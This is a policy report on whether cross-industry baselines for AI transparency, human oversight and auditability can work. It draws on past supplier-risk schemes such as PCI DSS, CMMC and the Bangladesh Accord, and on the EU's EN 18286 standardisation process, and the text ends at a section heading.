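# Shared minimum standards for AI transparency, human oversight and auditability across industries

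## What a shared minimum standard consists of

A shared minimum standard, or baseline, is a set of controls that every organisation in scope has to meet. A control is a specific, checkable measure, such as keeping a log of every automated decision. Businesses already rely on baselines. The payment-card industry has one for shops that handle card numbers, and software companies often show customers an information-security certificate instead of letting each customer inspect them. Standards bodies, governments and trade groups are now writing baselines for artificial intelligence. Much of this work concerns the transparency, human oversight and auditability of AI systems. People disagree about whether a baseline for these three properties can work across industries.

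### The buyer's problem

Large organisations buy from more suppliers than they can examine. Ponemon Institute's *State of Third-Party Risk Assessments* (2026) surveyed 1,465 IT and security staff and was issued with ProcessUnity, which sells supplier-risk software. It found that organisations had an average of 2,643 outside suppliers and had assessed 36 per cent of them. On average, 27 per cent of suppliers never answered the questionnaires, and 60 per cent of respondents reported waiting between four months and more than a year for a reply. These figures concern data security, where buyers have had a long time to learn what to ask, whereas with AI they may not know which suppliers to question. According to the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026), many health-care organisations keep incomplete or outdated lists of their vendors,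 and vendors do not report AI-specific risks such as leaks of training data.

A vendor with 300 customers can receive 300 questionnaires covering much the same facts in different words. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that large cloud companies commonly offer certificates and audit reports instead of individual audit rights, because so many customers share the same facilities.

If 300 employers all use the same 20 vendors, sharing inspections cuts the number needed from 6,000 to 20, though each employer still has to spend time reading the results. The trade-press article *Do two sizes fit all?* describes two services, TruSight and KY3P, through which banks have tried something similar with standard supplier questionnaires.

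Regulators accept pooling within limits. ESMA's *Guidelines on outsourcing to cloud service providers* (2025), from the EU's securities regulator, allow financial firms to use a cloud provider's certificates, or audits that several customers commission together, to reduce the work for both sides. For critical functions, the firm should first check that the certificate is current and covers the systems and controls that matter to it, that the certifier is qualified, and that someone has tested whether the controls work. The firm should also keep the right to inspect on site, and should aim not to rely on certificates alone over time. It remains responsible throughout. A baseline on these terms saves buyers from repeating the same checks, though each must still inspect whatever depends on its own use of the product.

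### Six working parts

To do this job, a baseline needs an agreed text, controls that somebody can check, a rule for who is responsible for each control, a check of those controls, a reason to adopt the baseline, and a sanction. The table shows all six for one invented rule, that companies selling or using a hiring tool must keep decision logs.

| Part | In the log rule | If this part fails |
|---|---|---|
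| Agreed text | Every employer asks for the same thing: a log of each automated decision, held for two years | Each employer words the rule its own way and the vendor answers them one by one |
| Checkable control | The log must show the date, software version, input, score and any human change | A vendor stores only error messages and truthfully reports that it keeps logs |
| Responsibility | The vendor's software writes the log and the employer stores it | Each side assumes that the other has it |
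| Check | An outsider picks fifty past decisions and looks for them in the log | The log stops recording in March and nobody notices until a rejected applicant sues |
| Reason to adopt | Large employers buy only from vendors that meet the rule | Only vendors that already had good logs sign up |
| Sanction | A vendor that fails loses its certificate, and customers may end their contracts | The vendor that failed sells on the same terms as the one that passed |

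The parts depend on one another. An auditor cannot test a control that the text leaves vague, and a sanction cannot apply until a check has found a failure. The official vocabulary covers only some of these parts. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) sets out the international terms for conformity assessment, meaning any procedure for showing that a product, system or organisation meets a standard. It defines a "scheme" as the rules that describe what assessors will look at, what the requirements are and how to assess them. A scheme can therefore be complete without members or penalties.

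A shared text and a reason to adopt it do not guarantee informative disclosure. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public bodies, wrote a common FactSheet of 23 open questions that American local governments put to AI vendors. In practice, vendors have to fill it in to join the coalition or sell to its members. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, scored 39 completed FactSheets on a three-point scale. On training data, 22 got the lowest mark, with answers as thin as "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one gave no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a metric without giving a number. Vendors did best at describing what their product is for, which marketing material would also cover. The coalition reviews the forms mainly for completeness, so vendors have little to lose by answering vaguely. Kuehnert and colleagues still think the FactSheet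 is useful for opening a conversation between agency and vendor, but it falls short as evidence of quality.

Responsibilities need to be spelled out even within one company. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models has developers assign four separate responsibilities for the most serious risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis published by the European Commission's digital department, concentrates on this measure because it needs more clarification than the neighbouring measures on resources and risk culture. One way to divide responsibility between companies is to write separate audit steps for each role. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers* do this for each control. For example, under control A&A-04, on legal compliance,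 the auditor works out which laws apply to the customer's use of AI and then reads the customer's contracts with its AI vendors.

A baseline can also require a check but specify little about what it involves. In September 2026 six American companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed with the White House to independent audits under a pact not backed by statute, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that the accord does not define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs an audit firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points undefined. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour.

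### Three properties of one hiring tool

For example, a software company develops and sells a tool that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. Under the EU AI Act, the company is the provider and an employer that uses the tool is the deployer.

Transparency means giving users, buyers or the public usable information about what an AI system is, what it does and what it was built from. For the hiring tool, the provider tells the employer what data it trained the tool on and which kinds of jobs it has tested the tool for. The employer tells applicants that software ranked them.

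Human oversight means that a competent person can understand, override or stop the system. In hiring, for example, a recruiter can see what drove a ranking, move a candidate up the list, and switch the tool off if it starts rejecting everyone with a foreign degree.

Auditability means that an outsider has enough records and access to check what a system did and how people governed it. For example, an inspector examining a hiring system a year later can establish which version of the software ranked a given applicant, what input it used, and whether the recruiter changed the result.

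The hiring tool can have one of these properties and lack the others. If the provider publishes a thorough description but the software keeps no logs, nobody can reconstruct why a particular applicant was rejected. Even with perfect logs, a recruiter with 400 applications to clear by Friday may accept every ranking without reading it, and an inspector would discover this too late to help the applicants. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, likewise hold that outsiders can evaluate a system that is not inherently transparent, as long as the documentation, data trail and logs exist. They also distinguish explainability, which means that people can follow how the system reaches its decisions, and add that both transparency and explainability make an audit easier.

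Buyers can ask about auditability before they sign a contract. NIST, the US standards agency, suggests in the playbook to its AI risk framework that organisations dealing with outside suppliers ask whether independent third parties can audit the system, and whether anyone can trace how it was developed and where the training data came from. NIST is revising the framework and will then update the playbook.

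### Who checks, and what the certificate means

In a first-party check, the supplier checks itself. In a second-party check, the buyer or somebody with a buyer's interest, such as a purchasing agent or a consumer group, checks the supplier. In a third-party check, the checker is independent of the supplier and has no interest as a user. The category depends on whom the checker acts for, so by ISO/IEC's definition an outside consultant who audits a company under that company's control makes a first-party check. ISO/IEC also distinguishes independence, which is freedom from another organisation's control, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the result. An auditor can be independent of the vendor that pays its fee but still have a reason to favour that vendor, because it wants to be hired again.

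Suppliers, buyers and outside laboratories may all test a product, but only a third party may certify it, according to the matrix in Standards Portal's *Conformity assessment approaches*. Certification is a written statement by an independent body that an organisation or product meets a standard. A supplier's own statement is called a supplier's declaration of conformity. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer written for NIST (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), explains that declarations generally suit cases where a failure would do little harm, where there are suitable penalties, or where there is a way to get bad products off the market. A baseline that relies on lighter checks therefore depends more on its sanctions.

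Accreditation is a recognised authority's confirmation that a certifying body is competent and impartial. Accreditation bodies declare their own compliance with the standard for accreditors, and peer review adds some confidence to this self-assessment. Their former world association, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), closed on 1 January 2026, according to a notice on IAF's *What is certification?* (2021). The notice directs readers to a new body, Global Accreditation Cooperation.

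The word "attestation" has two meanings. In ISO/IEC's vocabulary it covers any statement by a supplier, certifier or accreditor that conformity has been demonstrated. In the software trade it usually means an accountant's signed opinion on an organisation's description of its controls, as in the SOC 2 reports that many American business customers ask for. Neither is a warranty. The ISO/IEC definition, which Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces, comes with a note that such assurance "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees".

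A certificate may cover a company or its product. A management-system standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known AI standard, covers how an organisation runs a process and does not test how well its product performs. A product standard sets requirements for the product itself. Carnahan and Phelps use the example of a water pipe, where a standard might specify the pressure the pipe must withstand (a performance standard) or the gauge of copper (a design standard). For the hiring tool, a management-system auditor would check whether the provider has a procedure for finding bias and follows it, while a product tester would feed applications into the tool and measure the results. A provider could therefore pass the audit even if its tool failed the product test.

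Scope matters as much as type. In another of Carnahan and Phelps's examples, a standard for a coffee pot's cord gives no assurance about the heating element. Certificates also become less reliable over time, so many schemes repeat some of the original checks at intervals, a practice known as surveillance. Surveillance matters more for AI than for pipes, because a provider can retrain its model soon after an audit.

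### Three answers to whether a common floor can work

One answer is that demand from buyers is enough. Once a few large customers require a certificate, suppliers obtain it, and then they would rather show it to other customers than fill in more questionnaires. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) says that certifying a system helps its supplier enter foreign markets, avoid duplicate compliance work and reduce the risk of liability. *AI governance and standards* (2025), a policy paper from the International Chamber of Commerce, supports the use of purchasing to spread standards. It recommends building standards into procurement in preference to government-unique requirements, partly because this can guide smaller companies that take no part in writing standards towards a common approach. On this view, a government helps most as a large customer, and each national rule it adds makes the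 product more expensive to sell abroad.

Others hold that baselines work only with law behind them. Market demand protects what buyers care about, but an applicant rejected by a hiring tool is not the buyer. Kuehnert and colleagues list legal risk and competitive pressure among suppliers' reasons to disclose little. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025), which uses AI fairness as its case, describes third-party certification as limited and identifies the lack of standardised, enforceable certification as a gap. Product safety offers an older model. American rules require independent testing of children's products, and Carnahan and Phelps point out that the regulator backs this testing with civil and criminal penalties, import surveillance and recalls. Even ICC, which prefers market-driven standards, accepts that they are "not a substitute for the role of governments".

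The third answer is that AI is too varied, or too poorly measured, for a common minimum standard. The problem of variety may be permanent, because a hiring tool and a skin-cancer classifier fail in different ways, and a rule loose enough to fit both may require almost nothing of either. Practitioners interviewed for *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) described their AI governance as internal, ad hoc and specific to each use, though they took this as a reason to want a standard. Research could improve measurement. Verma and colleagues count the lack of standard audit tools and metrics among the main obstacles. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of AI audits, found that most performance evaluations measure the model alone. One audit of melanoma-classification "systems" reported only model-level figures such as sensitivity, the share of real cases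 the model catches, and left out the clinic and the people around the model. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has its own certification scheme for AI agents, has proposed something more limited than a common standard. It urged the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, to encourage a common minimum way of classifying AI incidents, and proposed risk measures that would stop short of "a single universal metric".

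## How earlier supplier risks got common baselines, and what followed

Older baselines provide evidence on all three answers. Since the late 1980s, card companies, accountants, banks, governments and clothing brands have tried to hold other firms to common minimum standards, and in a few cases someone has measured the results.

### Payment cards

Around 2000 each card brand had its own security programme for the shops and processors that handled its card numbers, so a shop that took Visa, Mastercard and American Express had to follow three sets of rules. In December 2004 the brands merged these into the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Five of them set up a council in 2006 to maintain it. The standard has 12 main requirements, including encrypting card data sent over public networks and restricting which staff can see it.

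The council writes the standard, and the card brands enforce it through their contracts with the banks that process shops' payments. The banks, in turn, contractually require their shops to comply. The largest merchants need a yearly outside assessment, while most small ones complete a self-assessment questionnaire. When a shop leaks card numbers, the brand can fine the bank, which passes the cost on to the shop, and the bank can stop processing the shop's payments. Few retailers could survive that, so the standard spread with little help from legislation.

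The penalties can be large, even for a company that has passed its assessment. In January 2009 Heartland Payment Systems, an American processor that had passed the previous year, disclosed that intruders had stolen card data from its network. Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies, and Heartland later agreed to pay up to $60 million to the banks that had issued the affected Visa cards.

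The best-known compliance figures come from Verizon, a telecoms company that also sells PCI assessments, and measure the share of companies that met every requirement at an interim check rather than at the yearly sign-off. In Verizon's 2015 report, according to Digital Transactions, 80 per cent of companies failed. Information Security Buzz gives pass rates of 48.4 per cent for 2015 and 55.4 per cent for 2016. *Payment Problems*, in Security Management, reports that the rate then fell three years running, to 27.9 per cent in 2019. Verizon or its partners assessed all of these companies, so they do not represent all shops. Still, a decade and a half after the brands agreed on one text, and although companies could be fined for breaking it, most of those in the sample failed the interim check. Verizon's explanation was that an assessment proves compliance only at one moment, and only for the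 sites and systems the assessor sampled.

It is harder to say whether compliance prevents theft. Verizon's 2017 report stated that none of the companies whose card breaches it had investigated was fully compliant when the breach happened. If compliance made no difference, roughly half of them should have been compliant, so the finding is some evidence that compliance helps. But investigators look for the gap the intruder used, and the 12 requirements are so broad that almost any such gap violates one of them. Companies that keep up with the standard probably also spend more on other security. The finding therefore shows that breaches and lapses occur together, but not how many breaches the standard prevented. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* still lists how to measure the effectiveness of a security control among the basic questions for companies that handle cards.

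### Reports and questionnaires that customers ask for

SOC 2 grew out of SAS 70, a standard that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants issued in 1992 for cases where a company had handed a task such as payroll to an outside firm. An auditor reported on the outside firm's controls, and the client's auditor could rely on that report when checking the client's accounts. Data centres and software companies began to advertise themselves as "SAS 70 certified", although the report concerned financial statements and was not a certification. The institute replaced SAS 70 in 2011 and created SOC 2 for security and related matters.

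In a SOC 2 engagement, an accountant examines a company's controls against published criteria. Security is always in scope, and the company chooses whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. The company designs its own controls to meet the criteria, so two companies' reports can describe quite different practices.

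ISO/IEC 27001 grew out of a code of practice for information security that Britain's trade department published in 1993. The code became a British standard in 1995, and the international standard for certification followed in 2005. A company assesses its own risks, compares its controls with a reference list (93 of them in the 2022 edition) and justifies any it leaves out. An outside body audits the company, issues a certificate valid for three years and makes surveillance visits during that time.

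Corporate customers demand both documents. Neither carries a fine. The accountant can give a critical opinion and the certifier can withdraw the certificate, but the customer decides what happens next. There is little evidence on whether companies that hold these documents suffer fewer breaches, and a simple comparison would mislead, because companies that can afford an audit can usually afford a security team as well. The two documents do show that buyers' demand can spread a baseline through a whole industry. Accountants now apply SOC 2 to AI products too.

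In 2005 several large American banks and the Big Four accounting firms started the Shared Assessments programme to standardise the questions banks ask suppliers. It produced a common questionnaire and procedures for verifying the answers on site. A supplier could fill in the form once and send it to every bank. The programme does not penalise false answers, so a false answer has consequences only if the bank's contract provides for them. Two decades later, the companies in Ponemon's survey still had not assessed most of their suppliers. The survey did not separate standard forms from companies' own, so the programme may have helped its users.

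### Cyber Essentials

The British government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 with a much shorter list of five technical controls: firewalls, secure settings, prompt software updates, control of user accounts and protection against malware. For the basic certificate, a company completes a questionnaire and a certifying body reviews it. For the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the company's systems. Government departments require a certificate for some contracts, and private buyers can do the same. A company that fails or lets its certificate lapse is not fined, but it may lose the chance to bid.

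In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a UK government speech for the scheme's tenth anniversary, the cybersecurity minister Feryal Clark said that certified organisations were 92 per cent less likely to make an insurance claim, and that the government could now "prove" the scheme drives better security. Pye Tait Consulting's official *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) came out the same day. Part of it reports what certified organisations believe. According to CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024), 69 per cent of those surveyed had noticed an increase in competitiveness, and 80 per cent agreed that certification can reduce the cost of a common, unsophisticated attack. On insurance, the evaluation cited an earlier figure of 80 per cent fewer claims, which came from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical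 authority.

Neither insurance figure isolates the effect of the certificate. Suppose that each year 25 in every 1,000 uncertified firms make a claim, against two in every 1,000 certified firms, a difference of 92 per cent. If the certified firms were already careful and would have made only five claims without the certificate, it prevented three claims and the firms' own habits account for the other 20. Claims may also undercount incidents at certified firms, because many certifiers include a free policy with the certificate, as CyberSmart notes, and a small firm that never shopped for insurance may forget that it can claim.

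A better test would look at firms that had to certify. The NCSC's *Cyber Essentials FAQs* describe a case that comes close, in which a large British wealth manager asked its network of more than 2,800 independent partner businesses to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus. They report a reduction of around 80 per cent in security incidents. Because the request went to the whole network, the result does not come only from careful firms that chose to certify. But the figure compares the network before and after, without a similar uncertified network as a control, and the wealth manager may have tightened other security measures at the same time.

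Uptake has been low. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* set the 92 per cent claim beside the number of certificates in force in February 2024, just over 31,000 among more than five million eligible organisations, or about 0.6 per cent. That share makes uptake look worse than it is, because most British businesses have no employees and little reason to certify. Even so, after ten years of official encouragement, the great majority of employers had not certified. The wealth manager achieved higher uptake with one request to its own partners.

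### The Pentagon's turn to outside certifiers, and back

American defence contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information, such as technical drawings, must meet 110 security requirements written by NIST. For years the Pentagon mostly relied on the contractors' own assurances that they complied. In 2019 the DoD Office of Inspector General picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth $1 million or more, and assessed the security controls at nine of them. FCW's *Defense contractors aren't securing sensitive information, watchdog finds* (2019) reports that the contractors were not consistently meeting the requirements. The findings showed that a contractor's signed promise was poor evidence of compliance, although nine firms from a non-random sample are not enough to estimate a failure rate for the industry.

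That year the Pentagon announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to move away from self-attestation. The Department of Defense's final rule, *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), came five years later, after a first version had drawn about 750 comments and the Pentagon had redesigned the scheme. The rule hardly changed the requirements, but it added an assessment that contractors must pass to win a contract. Depending on the contract, a contractor scores itself or hires an accredited assessor. A full pass requires meeting all 110 requirements. A score of at least 80 per cent can earn a conditional pass, which allows a limited set of gaps that the contractor must close within 180 days. Government assessors had by then examined only 357 organisations, and the Pentagon estimated that 8,350 medium and large ones would need an outside assessment.

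The first phase relied on self-assessment. Compulsory outside assessment was to begin in earnest on 10 November 2026, but the Pentagon suspended it four months earlier. The Department of War's announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), said the cost was driving innovative companies out of defence work. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, also blamed a severe shortage of assessors, MeriTalk reported. An accompanying memo told contracting officers to remove the requirement from solicitations and existing contracts, according to *The Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*, a summary by the law firm Cohen Seglias. Contractors must still meet the 110 requirements and assess themselves.

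The Cyber AB (2026), the non-profit body that accredits the assessors, objected that self-assessment had already failed, even with a federal law that penalises false claims for public money. It has an obvious interest in the answer, but it admitted to the Pentagon that its own self-assessment had been less rigorous than the practice assessment and the official one that followed. It added that IT staff have a conflict of interest when they must report their own shortcomings to their bosses. It also said that about 2,000 contractors had obtained certificates since early 2025, more than the 808 the Pentagon had forecast in its rule for the first two years combined. But the Pentagon had also forecast 4,452 assessments in the fourth year alone, and the more than 110 assessment firms would have needed to grow a good deal to complete them.

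A survey by CyberSheath, which sells compliance services to contractors, found self-assessed scores at a record high in 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*. But the share of contractors with high confidence in their own assessment fell from 94 per cent in 2024 to 89 per cent in 2025 and 65 per cent in 2026, and only 1 per cent called themselves fully ready for an outside assessment, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. Some contractors may have inflated their scores, while others may have learned, as the deadline approached, how much an assessor would ask for.

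Contractors largely welcomed the pause. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* that the Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and that Davies said over half supported the suspension and some reform. Most respondents would have had to pay under the scheme. Davies also complained that the scheme checked security at a single moment and ignored the machinery on a manufacturer's production line. The Cyber AB agreed with the first point and proposed continuous monitoring, with smaller follow-up assessments after network changes instead of a complete reassessment.

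In October the Pentagon's task force outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements* (DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Florida assessment firm sued in December, arguing that the Pentagon had bypassed public rulemaking. The debate has been about cost and capacity. The scheme was meant to reduce contractors' data losses, but neither the Pentagon's announcement nor the Cyber AB's reply gives figures on whether certified contractors lose less data.

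### Factory audits and the Bangladesh Accord

For years, clothing brands used certificates and audits to show that their suppliers treated workers decently. In August 2012 the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi obtained a certificate under SA8000, a labour standard written by an American non-profit. The Italian company that issued the certificate relied on an inspection by a local subcontractor. About three weeks later a fire at the factory killed more than 250 people, many of them trapped behind barred windows and locked exits. A Pakistani court later convicted two men of arson, so the auditors had not overlooked the cause of the fire, but exits are among the first things a safety audit should cover.

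The following April, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Large cracks had appeared the day before. A bank and shops on the lower floors closed, but factory managers called their workers back in. Auditors had visited at least two of the garment factories in the building under a code run by European retailers. The code covered working conditions but not the building's structure, so a factory could meet it even if the building was unsafe.

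Within weeks, brands and two international union federations signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. Unlike the earlier codes, the Accord had qualified engineers carry out the inspections and published the results for each factory. It also required brands to make sure that their suppliers could afford the repairs and to stop buying from any that refused to make them. The unions could take a brand that broke its promises to binding arbitration, and they did so twice. Both cases ended in settlements, one for $2.3 million. More than 200 brands eventually joined, covering over 1,600 factories, so an owner who refused to install fire doors risked losing most of his Western customers at once.

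By the Accord's own count, factories had repaired more than four-fifths of the hazards that engineers found in the initial inspections by the time the first agreement ended in 2018. This is stronger evidence than a compliance score, because an engineer can go back and check whether a fire door was installed. Nobody can say how many lives the Accord saved by itself, because Bangladesh's government and a group of North American brands ran inspection programmes over the same years, and the Rana Plaza disaster may have prompted factory owners to improve safety anyway.

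### Responsible Care

The clearest comparison of companies that joined a shared code with companies that didn't comes from the chemical industry. In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American trade association for chemical makers responded with Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety codes that it wrote and required its members to adopt. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed such codes only in industries that the public distrusts or considers inherently unsafe. Members largely reported on themselves in the first decade, and there was no explicit penalty for a company that signed up and changed nothing.

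Critics expected industry self-regulation to go wrong. Lenox (2004) discusses three hazards in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*. Polluting companies may join to benefit from the reputation of cleaner ones (adverse selection), members may reduce their efforts after joining (moral hazard), and outsiders may benefit from the industry's improved reputation without doing any work (free riding). The opposing theory held that companies in a respected association copy one another, so good practice spreads even without enforcement.

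In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested the two views with data from the federal register of toxic emissions, to which American factories above a certain size must report each year. They compared members of the programme with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996, weighting emissions by toxicity and adjusting for each plant's size and type. Members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

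Companies were not assigned to the programme at random, and members differed from non-members in ways that the adjustments may not have caught. The result therefore does not prove that Responsible Care made its members dirtier, but it makes it hard to believe that the programme cleaned them up much. Emissions were falling across the whole industry, so the programme would have looked more effective to anyone who studied only its members. Lenox attributed the decline mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). An industry representative told the newspaper that the association had since replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification.

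King later credited the research with helping to improve the scheme. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, from the Tuck School of Business, he argued that successful programmes need outside pressure on members (from campaign groups or the threat of regulation), an impartial check of compliance, and a forum for revising the rules.

### Conditions for success, and how AI compares

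These cases suggest that a baseline is more likely to work when buyers act together, somebody can observe failures, the technology changes slowly enough for written rules to keep up, and sanctions are severe enough to matter. These conditions are informed guesses, since they come from only a handful of schemes.

| Baseline | Buyers | Failures | Technology | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS | A few card brands control access | Fraud often traces back to one shop | Changes, but the data to protect stays the same | Fines, loss of card payments |
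| SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 | Many, each asking separately | Breaches may surface late or never | Changes steadily | Bad report or lost certificate |
| Cyber Essentials | Mostly scattered, some public contracts | Common attacks are easy to notice | Five basic controls that date slowly | Lost bids |
| CMMC | One, the Pentagon | Spies try to stay unnoticed | Changes faster than the rule | Lost contracts, until the suspension |
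| Bangladesh Accord | Over 200 brands acting together | An engineer can see a missing fire door | Buildings change slowly | Arbitration for brands, lost orders for factories |
| Responsible Care, 1990s | None, the trade association required it | Public register of emissions | Changes slowly | None explicit |

No condition was enough by itself. Responsible Care had some of the best public data of any scheme here, but the data mainly showed that the scheme was not working. CMMC had one enormous buyer with a severe sanction, but the buyer changed its mind. PCI DSS comes close to meeting all four conditions, but most companies in Verizon's 2019 figures still fell short of the standard.

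In most industries, AI buyers have too little power to impose a common standard on their suppliers. The hiring tool from the previous section might have thousands of employers as customers, none of whom can shut its vendor out of the market as Visa can shut out a shop. Governments and large banks have more bargaining power, and could use it as the wealth manager did with its partners. The AI market is more concentrated further up the supply chain, where a few developers supply the models inside other companies' products. A rule that bound those developers would cover many products at once, but an employer or small software vendor is poorly placed to impose one because it needs the model more than the developer needs its business.

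Failures of auditability, transparency and human oversight are not equally easy to detect. Anyone with access can discover missing records by asking for fifty past decisions, which makes auditability the easiest of the three to enforce. A buyer who reads the documents and knows what a good answer looks like can also spot weak transparency. Failed human oversight is much harder to see, since a recruiter who approves every ranking without thinking leaves the same approvals in the log as one who agreed after careful thought. Bias against foreign degrees would appear in the combined results of thousands of applicants, but a rejected applicant sees only their own. Card fraud is easier to detect because cardholders notice strange payments and banks can trace the stolen numbers to the shop where the cards were all used.

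AI differs most from the precedents in how fast the technology changes. Verizon counts 11 updates to PCI DSS in 21 years, a pace that suited the protection of card numbers. CMMC took seven years from its announcement to the planned start of outside assessments. On the same timetable, an AI baseline announced in 2019 would have predated GPT-3, and its outside assessments would have started when software agents could do a day's work unaided. Rules about records and human review should last longer than rules about the models themselves. Whatever model a vendor uses, an employer will still need to know which version ranked an applicant and whether a person changed the result. Since vendors can retrain their models between audits, the Cyber AB's proposal for smaller assessments after a change would suit AI better than a complete audit every three years.

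Sanctions for AI are uneven. A company that lets a voluntary certificate lapse may face only awkward questions from a customer, whereas FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers, can expel a firm from the industry. Judging by the Accord, who can start the process also seems to matter. Brands had little incentive to accuse one another, and the unions, whose members worked in the buildings, brought both arbitration cases. Job applicants have no such representative in the contract between an employer and the vendor of a hiring tool.

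## Who writes the AI standards, and what legal force they carry

Visa could punish Heartland because the card brands own both the rules and the network. The organisations that write AI standards have no such power. Companies can ignore these standards unless a buyer writes them into a contract or a legislature attaches a legal consequence to them. The European Union has a formal procedure for giving privately written standards legal effect. In the United States, Texas offers companies a defence in court if they follow a recognised framework.

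### The authors and how they decide

ISO and IEC, the main international standards organisations, write AI standards through a joint subcommittee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which produced ISO/IEC 42001. Its members are national standards bodies such as Britain's BSI, which send experts from companies, universities and government. The experts write drafts in working groups, and the national bodies vote on them. A final draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. Each country has one vote, so a multinational cannot vote in its own name, but its staff can join several national delegations.

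The European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, are private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, which can write new standards or adopt or adapt international ones. Once a European standard passes, every member has to issue it as a national standard without changes.

IEEE, an association of engineers, lets individuals or companies join the ballot group for a standard directly. At least 75 per cent of the group must return a ballot, and 75 per cent of those voting must approve. NIST does not hold a vote. Its staff wrote the AI Risk Management Framework (2023) after workshops and rounds of public comment, and the framework describes good practice but sets no threshold for passing. NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, known until June 2025 as the AI Safety Institute, which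 tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with their developers.

Private associations can move faster because they don't need national standards bodies to vote. The Cloud Security Alliance published its AI Controls Matrix, a list of 243 controls, in July 2025, a year before CEN and CENELEC approved their first standard for the EU AI Act.

| Author | Who approves the text | What can give it force |
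|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | National standards bodies worldwide | Contracts, or adoption as a European standard |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | European national standards bodies | Citation in the EU's Official Journal |
| IEEE | Individuals or companies in the ballot group | Contracts |
| NIST | The agency itself | State laws and government purchasing |
| Cloud Security Alliance | The association | Contracts |

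### One European standard, from request to citation

Since 1985, many EU product laws have set only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to European standards. The European Commission explained how this works for AI in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. EN 18286, which covers quality management for companies that provide AI systems, was the first standard to complete the process for the AI Act.

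The Commission starts the process by sending a request. It sent one for AI in 2023, before the Act had passed, and a revised version in 2025. The request covers the main duties for high-risk systems, including record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. CEN and CENELEC must report on their progress every six months and describe how they have involved small companies and civil society.

A JTC 21 working group then drafted the text. Its convenor comes from Small Business Standards, which represents small firms. The Commission ruled out the shortcut of adopting ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17, the part of the Act on quality management. The standard and the Act differ in their overall aim and in how they define risk. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its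 severity. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects 50 applicants and none of them finds out, the applicants have been harmed even though the vendor's objectives may be unaffected.

Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as observers. They explain the law and comment on drafts but do not vote or write the text. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft in the programme and found problems with the level of technical detail, the structure and scope of the standards, and how the standards fitted together.

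The draft of EN 18286 went to public enquiry in autumn 2025, a stage when anyone can send comments through a national standards body. The national bodies' formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to the standard's catalogue entry, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology rules. On 14 October, more than three years after the first request, the Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

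Before citing a standard, the Commission assesses it with a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The text should be consistent with EU law and leave no room for arbitrary choices, and any tests should be reproducible. Requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. EN 18286 fits this last criterion badly, since its October 2025 draft has clauses on both. But Article 17 itself regulates how the provider organises its work, which a standard confined to the product could not cover.

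The European Parliament or a member state can formally object that a cited standard falls short of the law's requirements, and the Commission then decides whether to maintain, restrict or withdraw the citation.

### What EN 18286 gives a provider

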